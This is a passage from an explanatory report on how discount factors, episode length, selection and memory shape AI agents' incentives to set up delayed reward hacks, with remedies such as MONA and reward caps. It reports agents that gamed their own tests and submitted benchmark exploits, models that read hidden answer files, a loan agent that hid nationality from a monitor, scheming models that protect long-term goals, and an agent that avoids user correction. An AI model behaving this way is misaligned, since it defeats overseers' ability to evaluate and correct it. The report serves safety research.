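The same ambiguity affects tests that agents write for themselves. *SWE-Marathon* used a language model to classify 526 failed attempts at long software tasks and found some weakness in the agent's own checking in 524. In one case, the agent's checks recorded 34,212 passes and no failures, but the work failed the stricter official tests. The agent gained nothing from that mistake, so an overseer who finds a weak test can't assume that training rewarded the agent for writing it.

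### When cheating is quicker than honest work

The exploits in earlier sections mostly delay the agent's reward, but on a long software task, cheating may be the quickest way to get it. The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* would take human experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The exploit attempts, some dozens of steps long, used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) as honest work on the same task.

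These figures fit the claim by Wang and colleagues that finding a weakness in an evaluation takes less computation than earning the same score honestly. They don't settle it, because none of the attempts earned any reward, and a successful exploit might have needed much more effort.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of steps. Most tokens in these runs were earlier text that the software resent to the model with each request. If the text grew steadily and the software resent all of it every time, total tokens would grow with the square of the number of steps, so an exploit that used a quarter of the tokens would have taken half the steps.

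An agent can also prepare by finding out how the evaluation works. The agents in *SWE-Marathon* had hours to inspect files, visible tests and material from the grading system, and to look for shortcuts.

If the only reward comes when the finished work passes, an agent that spends 40 steps preparing an exploit gives up no reward during those steps, because honest work would earn none along the way either. It may still lose its chance of passing honestly, so which route is better depends on how likely each is to succeed and how long each takes.

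Suppose honest work takes T steps and passes with probability p, while the exploit takes E steps and passes with probability q. A pass is worth 1 point and ends the task. The exploit is the better choice when

qγ^E > pγ^T

or equivalently

q/p > γ^(T−E)

If the exploit is quicker, T − E is positive, so the right-hand side gets smaller as γ falls. This means discounting makes the exploit more attractive. The table shows this for a 200-step exploit and honest work that takes 1,000 steps and passes 30% of the time.

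| γ | Effective horizon | Success rate at which the exploit breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 30% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 13.5% |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.01% |

Without discounting, the exploit is worthwhile only if it works at least as often as honest effort does. An effective horizon of 100 steps lowers that threshold to about one success in 10,000 tries, because the honest reward is so far away that it has almost no weight.

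A hard cut-off can have the same effect. If the agent counts only rewards in the next 500 steps, it counts the exploit's reward at step 200 but not the honest reward at step 1,000. In Camera Dropbox, the honest delivery came first, so some horizons were long enough for the intended behaviour but too short for the hack. When the exploit's reward comes first, any cut-off that includes the honest reward also includes the exploit's.

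This depends on when the agent receives its score. If every submission gets its score at the same fixed deadline, both payoffs have the same delay, γ cancels out, and only the success rates matter.

*SWE-Marathon* audited 1,300 attempts and found 132 in which the agent submitted work containing a clear exploit. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, so the exploits' success rate was apparently zero. An exploit that never succeeds is worth nothing at any discount factor. The designers also aimed to make obvious shortcuts take at least as much effort as honest work, which would remove the speed advantage.

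A perfect record over 132 cases is strong evidence against a high success rate, but not against a low one. If each exploit had an independent 2% chance of working, there would be about a 7% chance that all 132 would fail. In the example above, a 2% success rate would make the exploit better than honest work for any agent with an effective horizon below about 300 steps. The audit could also have missed exploits that left no trace.

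### Why task length is a different variable

A developer can change a task's length and its discount factor independently, and the two changes can have opposite effects on a delayed exploit.

Suppose again that weak tests lower the agent's reward by 0.1 and later raise its code score by 0.5. This time, the agent does other work between writing the tests and writing the program, and it earns the same reward for that work whichever tests it wrote. If the gain comes n steps after the loss, the break-even discount factor is 0.2^(1/n).

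| Steps from tests to program (n) | γ* | Effective horizon at γ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.984 | 63 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 would weaken the tests if the program came ten steps later, but not if it came a hundred steps later. Without discounting, the delay makes no difference, because the agent still loses 0.1 and gains 0.5. The delay also makes no difference at any γ above zero if the agent loses no reward for weak tests.

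A longer task can also encourage exploits by using the weak tests more often, giving the agent more chances to find a flaw, or making honest success less likely. One agent in *SWE-Marathon* gave up on honest work only after about 500 steps. Under the break-even calculation, an agent should start a worthwhile setup as early as possible, but this assumes the agent knows from the start how much reward each option will bring. An agent that discovers halfway through that the honest task is too hard may have a good reason to switch to an exploit late.

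In *SpecBench*, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, but size was only a weak predictor (R² of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers attribute the growth mainly to the number of ways features can interact, which increases much faster than the number of visible tests. That would produce larger gaps whatever discount factor the agents' developers had used.

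The amount of search also matters. In the same benchmark, an outer program repeatedly prompts the agent for new versions of its work and chooses between them by their visible scores. In one compiler task, the agent produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected a version that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. That choice required no far-sighted planning, because each version got its score as soon as it was finished.

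In an earlier study of code for graphics chips by the same researchers, more search widened the gap between how often agents improved the visible score and how often they improved real performance. The gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds of search to 57.8 after 100. The extra rounds gave the agents more chances to find an exploit but didn't change how much they valued later rewards.

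Models also behaved very differently on tasks of the same length. In *SWE-Marathon*, where each model made 200 attempts at the same 20 tasks, 26% of GPT-5.5's attempts ended with a clear exploit in the submitted work, compared with 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Task length can't explain this difference. The training horizon might, but so might other differences in training or in the software each model used.

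## What sets an agent's horizon in practice

A developer partly sets an agent's horizon by choosing the discount factor γ used in training. How far ahead rewards count also depends on other factors, including the value estimates, where episodes end, how the developer chooses between trained versions, and what the agent remembers from one task to the next. Because of these factors, an agent can learn to set up later rewards even when trained with γ = 0, or miss an exploit that would earn far more reward even when trained with γ = 1.

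### The written discount factor

Engineers often choose γ to keep learning stable. Tessler and Mannor trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with values of γ from 0.9 to 1. Performance peaked at around 0.99, even though they scored the agents on undiscounted total reward. Below that value the agents planned over too short a period, and above it noise made learning unstable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* reports a similar trade-off for agents that adjust the settings of a search algorithm. A very high γ can therefore make a long exploit optimal but also harder to learn.

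An agent's horizon also can't be inferred from γ without knowing the reward function. Tessler and Mannor prove that if episode length is known and γ is above zero, the reward can be altered so that a discounting agent ranks its options by their undiscounted total under the original reward. One way is to divide each reward by the discount that will apply to it. At γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for 0.12 of its value, so multiplying it by 8.2 restores its full weight. With every reward scaled this way, the agent acts as if it didn't discount, even though its nominal horizon is ten steps. This fails at γ = 0 because no multiplier can restore a weight of zero.

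Bonuses for progress can have a similar effect by accident. Suppose a developer gives the warehouse robot a bonus at each step for any increase in its predicted final count. If the prediction takes the mirror into account, the robot receives the bonus as soon as the mirror is in place, so even a very short horizon is long enough to make the setup worthwhile.

### Value estimates and the end of an episode

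Many algorithms don't wait for later rewards to arrive. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate V(s), the return the agent can expect from state s onwards. After each action the algorithm calculates how much better or worse things turned out than the critic expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The algorithm uses V(s′) in place of all later reward, so it can credit the robot for moving the mirror before the camera has counted any extra boxes.

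This works only once the critic has learned the mirror's value. Until then, the credit has to come from actual rewards. PPO, the algorithm from the Camera Dropbox experiment, commonly adds up the later values of δ with weights of (γλ)^l, where l is the number of steps of delay and λ is another number between 0 and 1 (*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, 2025). Even with γ = 1, a λ of 0.95 gives a surprise 100 steps later a weight of only 0.6%. With an accurate critic, λ doesn't change which actions look best, but it can greatly slow the discovery that a long setup leads to more reward.

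When an episode ends, there is no later reward to estimate, so the learning code usually multiplies V(s′), the estimated value of the next state, by zero at the final step. *AdaGamma* (2026), a paper on discount factors that vary from state to state, shows this method. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a set of training environments for language-model agents, provides a signal that marks when to apply it.

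If the code ignores that signal, or if engineers treat a time limit as an interruption rather than the end of the episode, the critic keeps counting reward that the agent will never collect, and short episodes no longer limit the horizon. Suppose the robot has five steps left in its shift and γ = 0.99. Honest work is worth 4.9 points and the three-step mirror setup is worth 3.9, so the robot should deliver boxes. If the critic is trained as though the shift continues forever, the totals become 100 and 194, and the robot pushes the mirror just before the warehouse resets.

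### Language models trained on a final outcome

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually treat each token as an action and the whole response as an episode. The model gets one reward at the end, for example for a correct answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also calls this common practice.

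The main reason for setting γ = 1 is the length of the responses. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 1,000-token answer would be worth about 0.00004 at the first token. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that discounting would suppress the signal that training is meant to optimize. With γ = 1, every token gets the same return however long the response is.

Delay then doesn't reduce the value of a reward, so an exploit with a long setup is worthwhile whenever it succeeds more often than honest work. The horizon still ends with the episode.

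For agents that use tools over many turns, developers often treat the whole interaction as a single action. Liu and colleagues point out that this fixes γ at 1 and removes any incentive to finish quickly. It also gives every step of an attempt the same credit. GRPO, a popular algorithm, makes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt out of four succeeds, with a reward of 1 against 0 for the rest, every step of that attempt gets a score of about +1.7 and every step of the others about −0.6. If the successful attempt began by writing weak tests, training reinforces that step as strongly as the last one.

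Preparation lowers the reward only when something penalizes length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a typical rule: a wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − wL, where w is a small penalty per token. Yang and colleagues also describe hard limits, beyond which an answer earns nothing, and graduated penalties that begin at a threshold. The table uses invented numbers to compare honest work that takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time with an exploit that takes 1,500 tokens.

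| Training rule | Success rate the exploit must exceed |
|---|---|
| γ = 1, no length penalty | 60% |
| γ = 0.9999 | 63.1% |
| Penalty of 0.0001 per token | 63.5% |
| Hard limit of 2,000 tokens | 60% |
| Hard limit of 1,200 tokens | no rate is high enough |

A hard limit therefore either leaves preparation unpenalized or makes it impossible. Other limits on length come from the software. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an account of an agent that searches the web, reports that an agent without memory management can run out of room for text within ten rounds. Discarding unneeded documents extended single runs to more than 50 rounds. This made much longer setups possible without changing the reward.

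Moonshot is also an exception to the rule about γ. To encourage shorter searches, it multiplies the reward for step i of a correct run by γ^(T−i), where T is the number of steps and γ is below 1. If γ were 0.95, ten extra steps of preparation would reduce the first step's reward by about 40%.

Experiments suggest that discounting is workable. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". The model needed fewer turns when γ was lower, approaching the optimum of about 5.6 turns, which requires halving the remaining range with each guess. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports 88.1% accuracy on school mathematics problems with γ = 0.98, compared with 87.1% with γ = 1.

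Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied the discount only to the tokens a model uses for reasoning. On the same kind of problem, answers became 22% shorter for one model and 13% shorter for another, with almost no change in accuracy. They also prove that when the only reward is for final success, a γ close enough to 1 favours the policies with the highest success rate and uses length only to choose between equally successful ones. To a first approximation, a policy with success rate p and average successful length L is worth

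p(1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

A slight discount is therefore a weak defence against an exploit that raises the success rate. If 500 tokens of preparation raise the success rate from 60% to 70%, the exploit still has a higher expected discounted reward at any γ above about 0.9997. A stronger discount would deter it, but Ayoub and colleagues found that discounting too heavily can also reduce accuracy. If cheating is quicker than honest work, any discount favours cheating.

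### Selection between trained versions

Developers usually train several versions of an agent, compare the results and continue with the best. Selecting versions this way can favour far-sighted behaviour even if each version trains only on immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

Their title refers to an algorithm that changes the data it will later receive, as when a recommender changes its users. They built a very simple test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

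| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, whatever the agent did before. The break-even discount factor is therefore 0.5, and an agent with γ = 0 should defect. An agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation stands for any investment in later reward that the designer wanted a myopic agent to ignore, though it isn't harmful here.

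Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, at γ = 0, and these agents passed. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks the learners by their reward on the last of those steps, replaces the bottom 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. When the population was large and T was small, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still trained with γ = 0.

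A longer time-scale explains part of the result. A learner that has cooperated for several steps starts the final step in a better position than one that has defected, so selection tends to keep the cooperator. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even at T = 1. The paper explains this with an example in which five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so selection replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. The copy also earns 0.5 at first, because its environment still has a cooperative past, but the original defector now earns −0.5. One round later, both defectors earn −0.5 and the remaining cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts copying cooperators.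 Selection favours cooperation without any agent having to look ahead, because agents that cooperate now have usually cooperated before.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning at γ = 0 with no outer loop. The agent can't see its previous action, so it averages the rewards that followed each choice. If it usually repeats itself, the rewards it averages for each action come mostly from steps that followed the same action, and cooperating can look as good as defecting. When the researchers gave the agent a particular starting state and one artificial memory of defecting for a poor reward, it settled on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without this setup, it always learned to defect, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible.

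The same pattern appeared in a prediction task, where a deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict later. Models passed the test with ordinary training but often failed when population-based training was added.

They then simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both what users liked and which users came back. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained with population-based training caused more change than the others when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below.

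Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that invests in one copy then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the prisoner's dilemma test, this brought cooperation down to near the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. Context swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures, but it didn't work for the news recommender. The researchers think the copies became different from each other, so what a learner had learned in one was no longer right for the next.

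A company could create a similar outer loop without any special algorithm, for example by training several versions of a recommender on single clicks and keeping whichever has the most active users after a month. Choosing once between a few versions is much weaker selection than the experiments used, and Krueger and colleagues found fewer failures with smaller populations and longer intervals. But the horizon would still include that month, whatever γ was.

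### Memory that carries over between tasks

An agent can also benefit from past preparation if it remembers earlier tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid opportunities to cheat in text-based games and automatically recorded whether language models used them. One game was Wordle, where the player has a few attempts to guess a five-letter word. The models could also access a set of files, one of which contained the answer.

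The researchers had each model play 20 runs of ten games, with full memory of the earlier games in the run. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes read the answer file, though often only after several games. Once they had read it, they almost always read it again in later games. Two other models, from Qwen and Kimi, never cheated in this version of the test.

One interpretation is that the search for the file is a setup cost spread over later games. If the search costs C in effort and the file saves b in each game, looking for it is worthwhile when

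nb > C

where n is the number of games left. A search that costs three games' worth of savings wouldn't be worthwhile in a single game, but it would be at the start of a series of ten. In a separate test with single games, models cheated less when the file was harder to find, which fits the idea that search effort matters.

Roth and colleagues didn't test this interpretation, and some of their results are evidence against it. A model that planned ahead should search in the first game, when it has the most to gain, but the first hack often came in a later game. The instructions also said that opening files didn't count as a turn, so the model lost nothing in the game by searching.

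Memory alone could explain why the cheating continued, because a model that remembers where the answer is has no setup left to do. Differences between runs could also contribute. If half the runs cheated in 90% of games and the other half never did, a game that followed a hack would have a 90% chance of another one, compared with 45% overall, even if no model had learned anything from its first hack. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling models in advance how many games remained. Only a model that searches to benefit later games should search less when few are left.

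### Plans that would pay but are never found

The break-even calculation finds the best available plan, but training can reinforce a plan only if the agent comes across it. Krueger and colleagues describe this difference by calling an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learning algorithm would pick the behaviour up given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the agent does it.

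Long setups are hard to find by chance. Yang and colleagues note that the probability of producing a correct sequence of steps falls exponentially with its length. An agent that has a 50% chance of taking the right action at each of ten steps completes the setup about once in 1,000 attempts. If the chance is 5%, it does so about once in ten trillion. At those odds, even an agent trained with γ = 1 would practically never find the exploit, however large the reward.

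Several things can make an exploit easier to discover. In the test-writing experiment, training could probably approach the exploit gradually. Some methods in Yang and colleagues' survey start the model near the end of a known solution and then move the starting point back. If a starting point includes half of an exploit's setup, the agent needs far less luck to find the rest. Language models have also read about cheating and software bugs, so they don't search at random. Roth and colleagues quote models that noticed a flaw in a game's code and immediately explained how to use it.

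Therefore, if an agent doesn't use an exploit, the developer can't tell whether the exploit is unprofitable or the agent hasn't found it. If the agent hasn't found it, more training or a more capable model could change the behaviour without any change in γ.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Turner (2022), in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, argues that a trained agent need not want reward. In the usual algorithms, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led to it. Those computations may not be aimed at getting reward. A robot trained on the camera's count might come to pursue boxes in the chute, or learn habits that work in warehouses. If it never moved the mirror during training, no update reinforced doing so. It could understand that moving the mirror would raise its count and still have no interest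 in doing it, just as a person can know that an addictive drug would feel good and still avoid it.

On this view, the break-even discount factor shows which behaviours training would reinforce if the agent tried them, not what the agent wants. We therefore can't use it alone to predict that an agent will work out and carry out an exploit it has never tried. This weakens the argument by Bengio and colleagues that a capable agent would tamper with its reward without ever having seen tampering succeed.

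The argument is less reassuring once an agent has tried the exploit. Ordinary training produced agents that blocked the camera in Camera Dropbox, and the outcome is the same whether they wanted reward or had simply acquired the habit. Training on many different tasks might also favour a general aim such as satisfying the grader, because successful behaviour earns a high score on every one of those tasks. How often this happens is an empirical question.

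The Wordle models give only indirect evidence. In a separate experiment on three games, Roth and colleagues varied how much the instructions emphasized winning, from asking the model to win to threatening to replace it if it lost. The threats and promised rewards made little difference to how often models cheated, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure. In one run, Gemini declined to use a bug because it broke the rules, then considered looking for where the game stored the secret word. That looks more like a mixture of partly conflicting habits than pursuit of a single quantity. But a reward mentioned in a prompt isn't the reward that trained the model, so these results can't settle what training taught it to pursue.

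### Goals that reach past the episode

If an agent's goals can differ from its reward, they can also have a different horizon. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility that a model acquires a goal about what happens after the episode ends. Such a model might behave well in training because good scores protect its goal from further changes or help it gain power later. For this agent, earning reward in training is part of the setup, and we can't infer from γ or the episode length how long it is prepared to wait.

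One argument for expecting such goals is that goals have no time limit unless something adds one. A model that learns to value working software may care whether the software still works next month. Training depends only on behaviour within episodes, so it puts no direct pressure against a longer-term goal that leads to the same behaviour there. Carlsmith also considers a second route, in which training gives a model a long-term goal because that is an easy way to make it try hard for reward.

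The main reply is that long-term goals sometimes lead a model to give up reward in the current episode for something it wants later, and training pushes against that choice. Developers can look for such goals by offering a model many chances to make this trade. Planning around a distant goal also takes extra reasoning, which length penalties discourage. And if agents mostly acquire local habits, which is consistent with Turner's argument, they may have no long-term goal to protect.

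These pressures have limits. A robot that spends one step in a thousand on a longer project loses 0.1% of its reward, which ordinary noise in training could easily hide. A model that understands its training could also recognise the developer's offers as tests and decline them to protect its goal. Carlsmith's personal estimate, based on argument, is that the probability of scheming is about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it.

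Developers may also be wrong about how long an episode is. Carlsmith distinguishes the period over which training pushes a model to increase reward from the period that developers call an episode. Krueger and colleagues' myopic agents had an official horizon of one step, but selection across steps made some of them cooperate with their future selves. If developers find a model working toward reward that comes after the official end of an episode, they therefore have to check for an outer training loop before concluding that the model has a long-term goal.

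## Ways to make the setup not worth its cost

A lasting exploit is worthwhile when γ^k exceeds c/(c+g), where γ is the discount factor, k is the number of setup steps, c is the reward lost at each setup step, and g is the extra reward at each step afterwards. To make the exploit less worthwhile, a designer can shorten the agent's horizon, reduce the gain, increase the total reward lost during setup, or raise p, the chance per step that somebody discovers the exploit. Some of these changes stop working once the agent's horizon is long enough.

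### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

Setting γ to zero removes the incentive to push the mirror, but it also removes the incentive for any useful work that takes more than one step. MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, gets the missing foresight from an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The overseer estimates how much each action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and the agent receives that estimate as part of its immediate reward. Ordinary training maximizes

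r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

while MONA maximizes only

r₁ + A

where A is the overseer's approval of the action.

To train this way, the researchers let the agent run through the task as usual, cut the record into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply a standard algorithm. Since every episode ends after one step, no estimate of later reward enters the update. The approval can come from a person, a hand-written rule or a model trained on people's preferences. It can even come from a slow process such as a research project, because the agent needs it only during training. The approval shouldn't depend on what happened after the agent acted.

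Suppose the warehouse robot can deliver a box for 1 point or push the mirror for nothing. Under MONA it pushes the mirror only if the overseer's approval for pushing is more than 1 point higher than for delivering. In general, a setup step is worthwhile when

A(setup) − A(honest) > c

The discount factor, the length of the setup and the later gain no longer affect the robot's choice. The robot may be able to predict that the mirror would double its count, but this doesn't raise the score for pushing the mirror. If the overseer mistakes the push for tidying up and gives it 2 extra points, the robot will push. That would be a single-step hack, which the overseer could catch by judging that one action more accurately.

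Theorem 3.1 of the paper, the myopic training result mentioned earlier, also covers the approval. The only causal paths that matter to a MONA agent lead through the state its action produces to the immediate reward and the approval, so it has no incentive to prepare for later rewards or approvals. It still has an incentive to manipulate the present approval, for example by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. An overseer could ask the agent to explain each action first, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step hacks more likely.

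Since MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, it has to be combined with better evaluation of single steps.

### What MONA achieved

In the test-writing experiment, the two training methods differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the earlier step of writing tests. The MONA agent earned less observed reward but wrote better programs. On the problem about capitalizing words, it tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces, while the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string. Both agents gave some wrong expected outputs. After about 500 training steps, the MONA agent solved the list-sorting problem by calling Python's sorting function, while the ordinary agent returned the list unchanged.

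Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so the MONA agent had come across the hacks it ended up avoiding. But its reward gave it no reason to write thorough tests, since ten copies of one correct test could get full marks. It began with tests that were mostly correct but narrow, and the program's score couldn't push it towards trivial ones. A model that began with trivial tests might have kept writing them.

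The loan experiment shows how much observed reward MONA can give up. The agent earned 1 point when its decision matched the recorded answer and lost 1 point otherwise. In the constructed data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, compared with 1 point for an agent that uses it. MONA reached roughly 0.4, and ordinary training scored higher.

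The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The monitor that penalized mentions of nationality contributed little to this difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the monitor rewarded such mentions, and the ordinary agent still hid the nationality in the tone of its summary. The difference seems to have come from MONA giving the summary no credit for the later decision.

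Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training, with its long horizon, to teach the agents to collude by taking turns winning for a penny, which pays only if the rival returns the favour later. The agents tried this and briefly earned more, but they ended up bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the complicated learning setup.

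Other groups can repeat the gridworld experiments because the researchers published the code. The language-model experiments are harder to repeat exactly because the training procedure includes proprietary details.

### How good the forecast has to be

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would collect after the action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. They also prove that if the approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, the agent follows a best possible policy. Short-sighted training therefore doesn't have to lead to poor performance, and it can improve on imitating an expert.

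However, the reward in these theorems is the observed reward. An overseer who correctly forecast the camera's count would rate pushing the mirror highly. At γ = 0.99, counting every box twice forever is worth 100 extra points, so the robot would push the mirror despite its one-step horizon. MONA prevents the exploit only if the overseer's approval rewards progress towards the intended result, as it did in Camera Dropbox.

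In practice, the safest approach in their ranking is for overseers to predict how well they could finish the task themselves after the agent's action. This limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching what the agent does next. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, whose prices might reflect the value of more ambitious plans. But traders profit from predicting the reward, so they might bid up an exploit that the overseer had missed. The least safe approach is to calculate approval from the final reward, which turns MONA back into ordinary training. In the loan experiment, hacking returned when the researchers computed approval from actual outcomes.

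Requiring an overseer to see the point of an action also excludes good plans that nobody understands. A MONA agent would have struggled to learn AlphaGo's famous move, for example. In 2025, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised better monitoring first, but they thought MONA might already be necessary where a developer can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures.

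### Between one step and a whole episode

A designer who finds one step too restrictive can extend the optimization horizon to M steps. The agent then maximizes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(M−1)r_M + A_M

where A_M is the overseer's approval at the end of the M steps. M = 1 gives MONA, and raising M to the length of the episode brings back ordinary training.

The safe horizon depends on the overseer's judgement as well as the length of the setup, because the overseer's approval can move the break-even point in either direction. With the ten-step setup that doubles the robot's reward, and no discounting, the exploit earns M − 20 more points than honest work within M steps, for M above 10. The break-even point is therefore M = 20 if the overseer is neutral. It rises to 25 if the overseer would subtract 5 points on seeing the mirror in front of the camera, and falls to 15 if the overseer would be impressed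 by the high count and add 5 points.

The size of a step also matters, because an agent can prepare and carry out an entire exploit within a single step if that step covers an hour of work. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and that no single step can do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very short.

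No value of M guarantees that the agent will skip the setup, though. Even a one-step agent would move the mirror if that happened to earn a tidiness bonus.

### Objections to myopic training

Training on one step at a time doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next piece of text, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) questions the value of short-sighted training because, in Farquhar and colleagues' summary, a network could learn to do its own optimizing while it runs. They also cite Ngo for the concern that a model with an established character might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage.

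They accept that this could happen, and claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. They add that an obscure plan earns no extra reward or approval under MONA and probably has its own disadvantages, so training should favour plans that make sense to the overseer.

That reply is convincing when the setup lowers the immediate reward or the approval, because each update then makes the setup less likely. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that started out blocking the camera unlearned the habit. The reply is weaker when the setup lowers neither, because training then doesn't discourage it, and a habit or goal that the model acquired elsewhere could survive.

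A developer can also bring back the longer horizon by accident, for example by training several MONA agents and keeping the one with the highest total return. This selects for behavior that earns later rewards, as population-based training did with the myopic learners studied by Krueger and colleagues.

### Capping the gain

Holtman leaves the horizon alone and limits how much tampering can earn. He imagines an agent whose reward at each step is the number of new paperclips that a sensor reports. If the agent could make the sensor report 10^10000, even a 1% chance of success would outweigh any amount of honest production. He therefore replaces the reading with

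min(reading, cap)

and suggests a cap of, say, 5,000, a high estimate of what the agent could ever make in one step. Tampering can now earn at most 5,000 points per step. The setup cost stays the same, because it consists of the paperclips that the agent doesn't make while it is busy with the sensor.

Suppose the agent makes 4,000 paperclips per step by working honestly, and tampering stops production for ten steps. Then c is 4,000 and g is at most 1,000, so the break-even discount factor is 0.8^(1/10) ≈ 0.978, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 45 steps. Without the cap, a successful fake reading of 10^10000 would make tampering worthwhile at any discount factor used in practice. But the cap still fails for an agent with γ = 0.99, because tampering is then worth 13% more than honest work.

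A cap of 4,100 would raise the threshold to about 405 steps, and a cap of 4,000 would remove the gain. But the agent would then have no incentive to learn to make more than 4,000 paperclips. Holtman suggests letting people update the cap as the agent's abilities change.

A cap works better if tampering is unlikely to succeed. If tampering has a 1% chance of working, and the agent loses only the ten steps when it fails, the expected gain falls to 10 points per step. With the cap of 5,000, the threshold for the effective horizon then rises to about 4,000 steps.

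Capping individual rewards doesn't help when an exploit earns rewards of ordinary size. The second box in Camera Dropbox was worth 1 point, like the first, so a cap of 1 point per step would have changed nothing. Capping the total for deliveries at 1 point per episode would have removed the incentive. In the test-writing experiment, the program already couldn't score more than 1 for passing its tests, and the exploit let a bad program get full marks.

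Once the gain has a limit, a designer can set a penalty that exceeds it. Holtman proposes alarm sensors around the paperclip counter and the agent's computer, with a penalty for setting them off equal to β times the largest total reward that tampering could bring. If the agent has a 99% chance of getting past the alarms, β = 200 makes the expected penalty twice the largest possible gain. The agent would have to pass the alarms during the setup, so the penalty makes the setup less worthwhile, and discounting doesn't shrink it relative to the later gain.

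The penalty has to grow with the horizon. With a cap of 5,000, the largest total is 500,000 points at γ = 0.99 and 5 million at γ = 0.999. But a very large penalty might lead the agent to divert effort to building defences around the alarms, possibly endangering bystanders. Holtman doesn't test these proposals in experiments, and how well they work depends partly on how accurately the agent predicts the effects of its actions.

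### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent that can rewrite its reward function may gain by making the function more generous. Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy that they trace back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can change their own code. An ordinary agent judges each future state by the reward function that will be in force at that time:

R₁(S₁) + R₂(S₂) + R₃(S₃) + …

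The remedy is to judge every future state by the function in force now:

R₁(S₁) + R₁(S₂) + R₁(S₃) + …

Suppose the warehouse robot could spend ten steps rewriting its reward program to give 100 points per step for doing nothing. The present program gives 1 point per box, so it would give those idle steps no points. Judged by the present program, the rewrite loses points both during the setup and afterwards, so no discount factor makes it worthwhile.

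The remedy has two versions, which differ in how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. In the first, the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change what it does, so it has an incentive to protect the present function, even if it is wrong. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, where the reward program mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. In the second, the agent plans as if it would always follow its present reward function. It has no reason to avoid the user or alter the reward values, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

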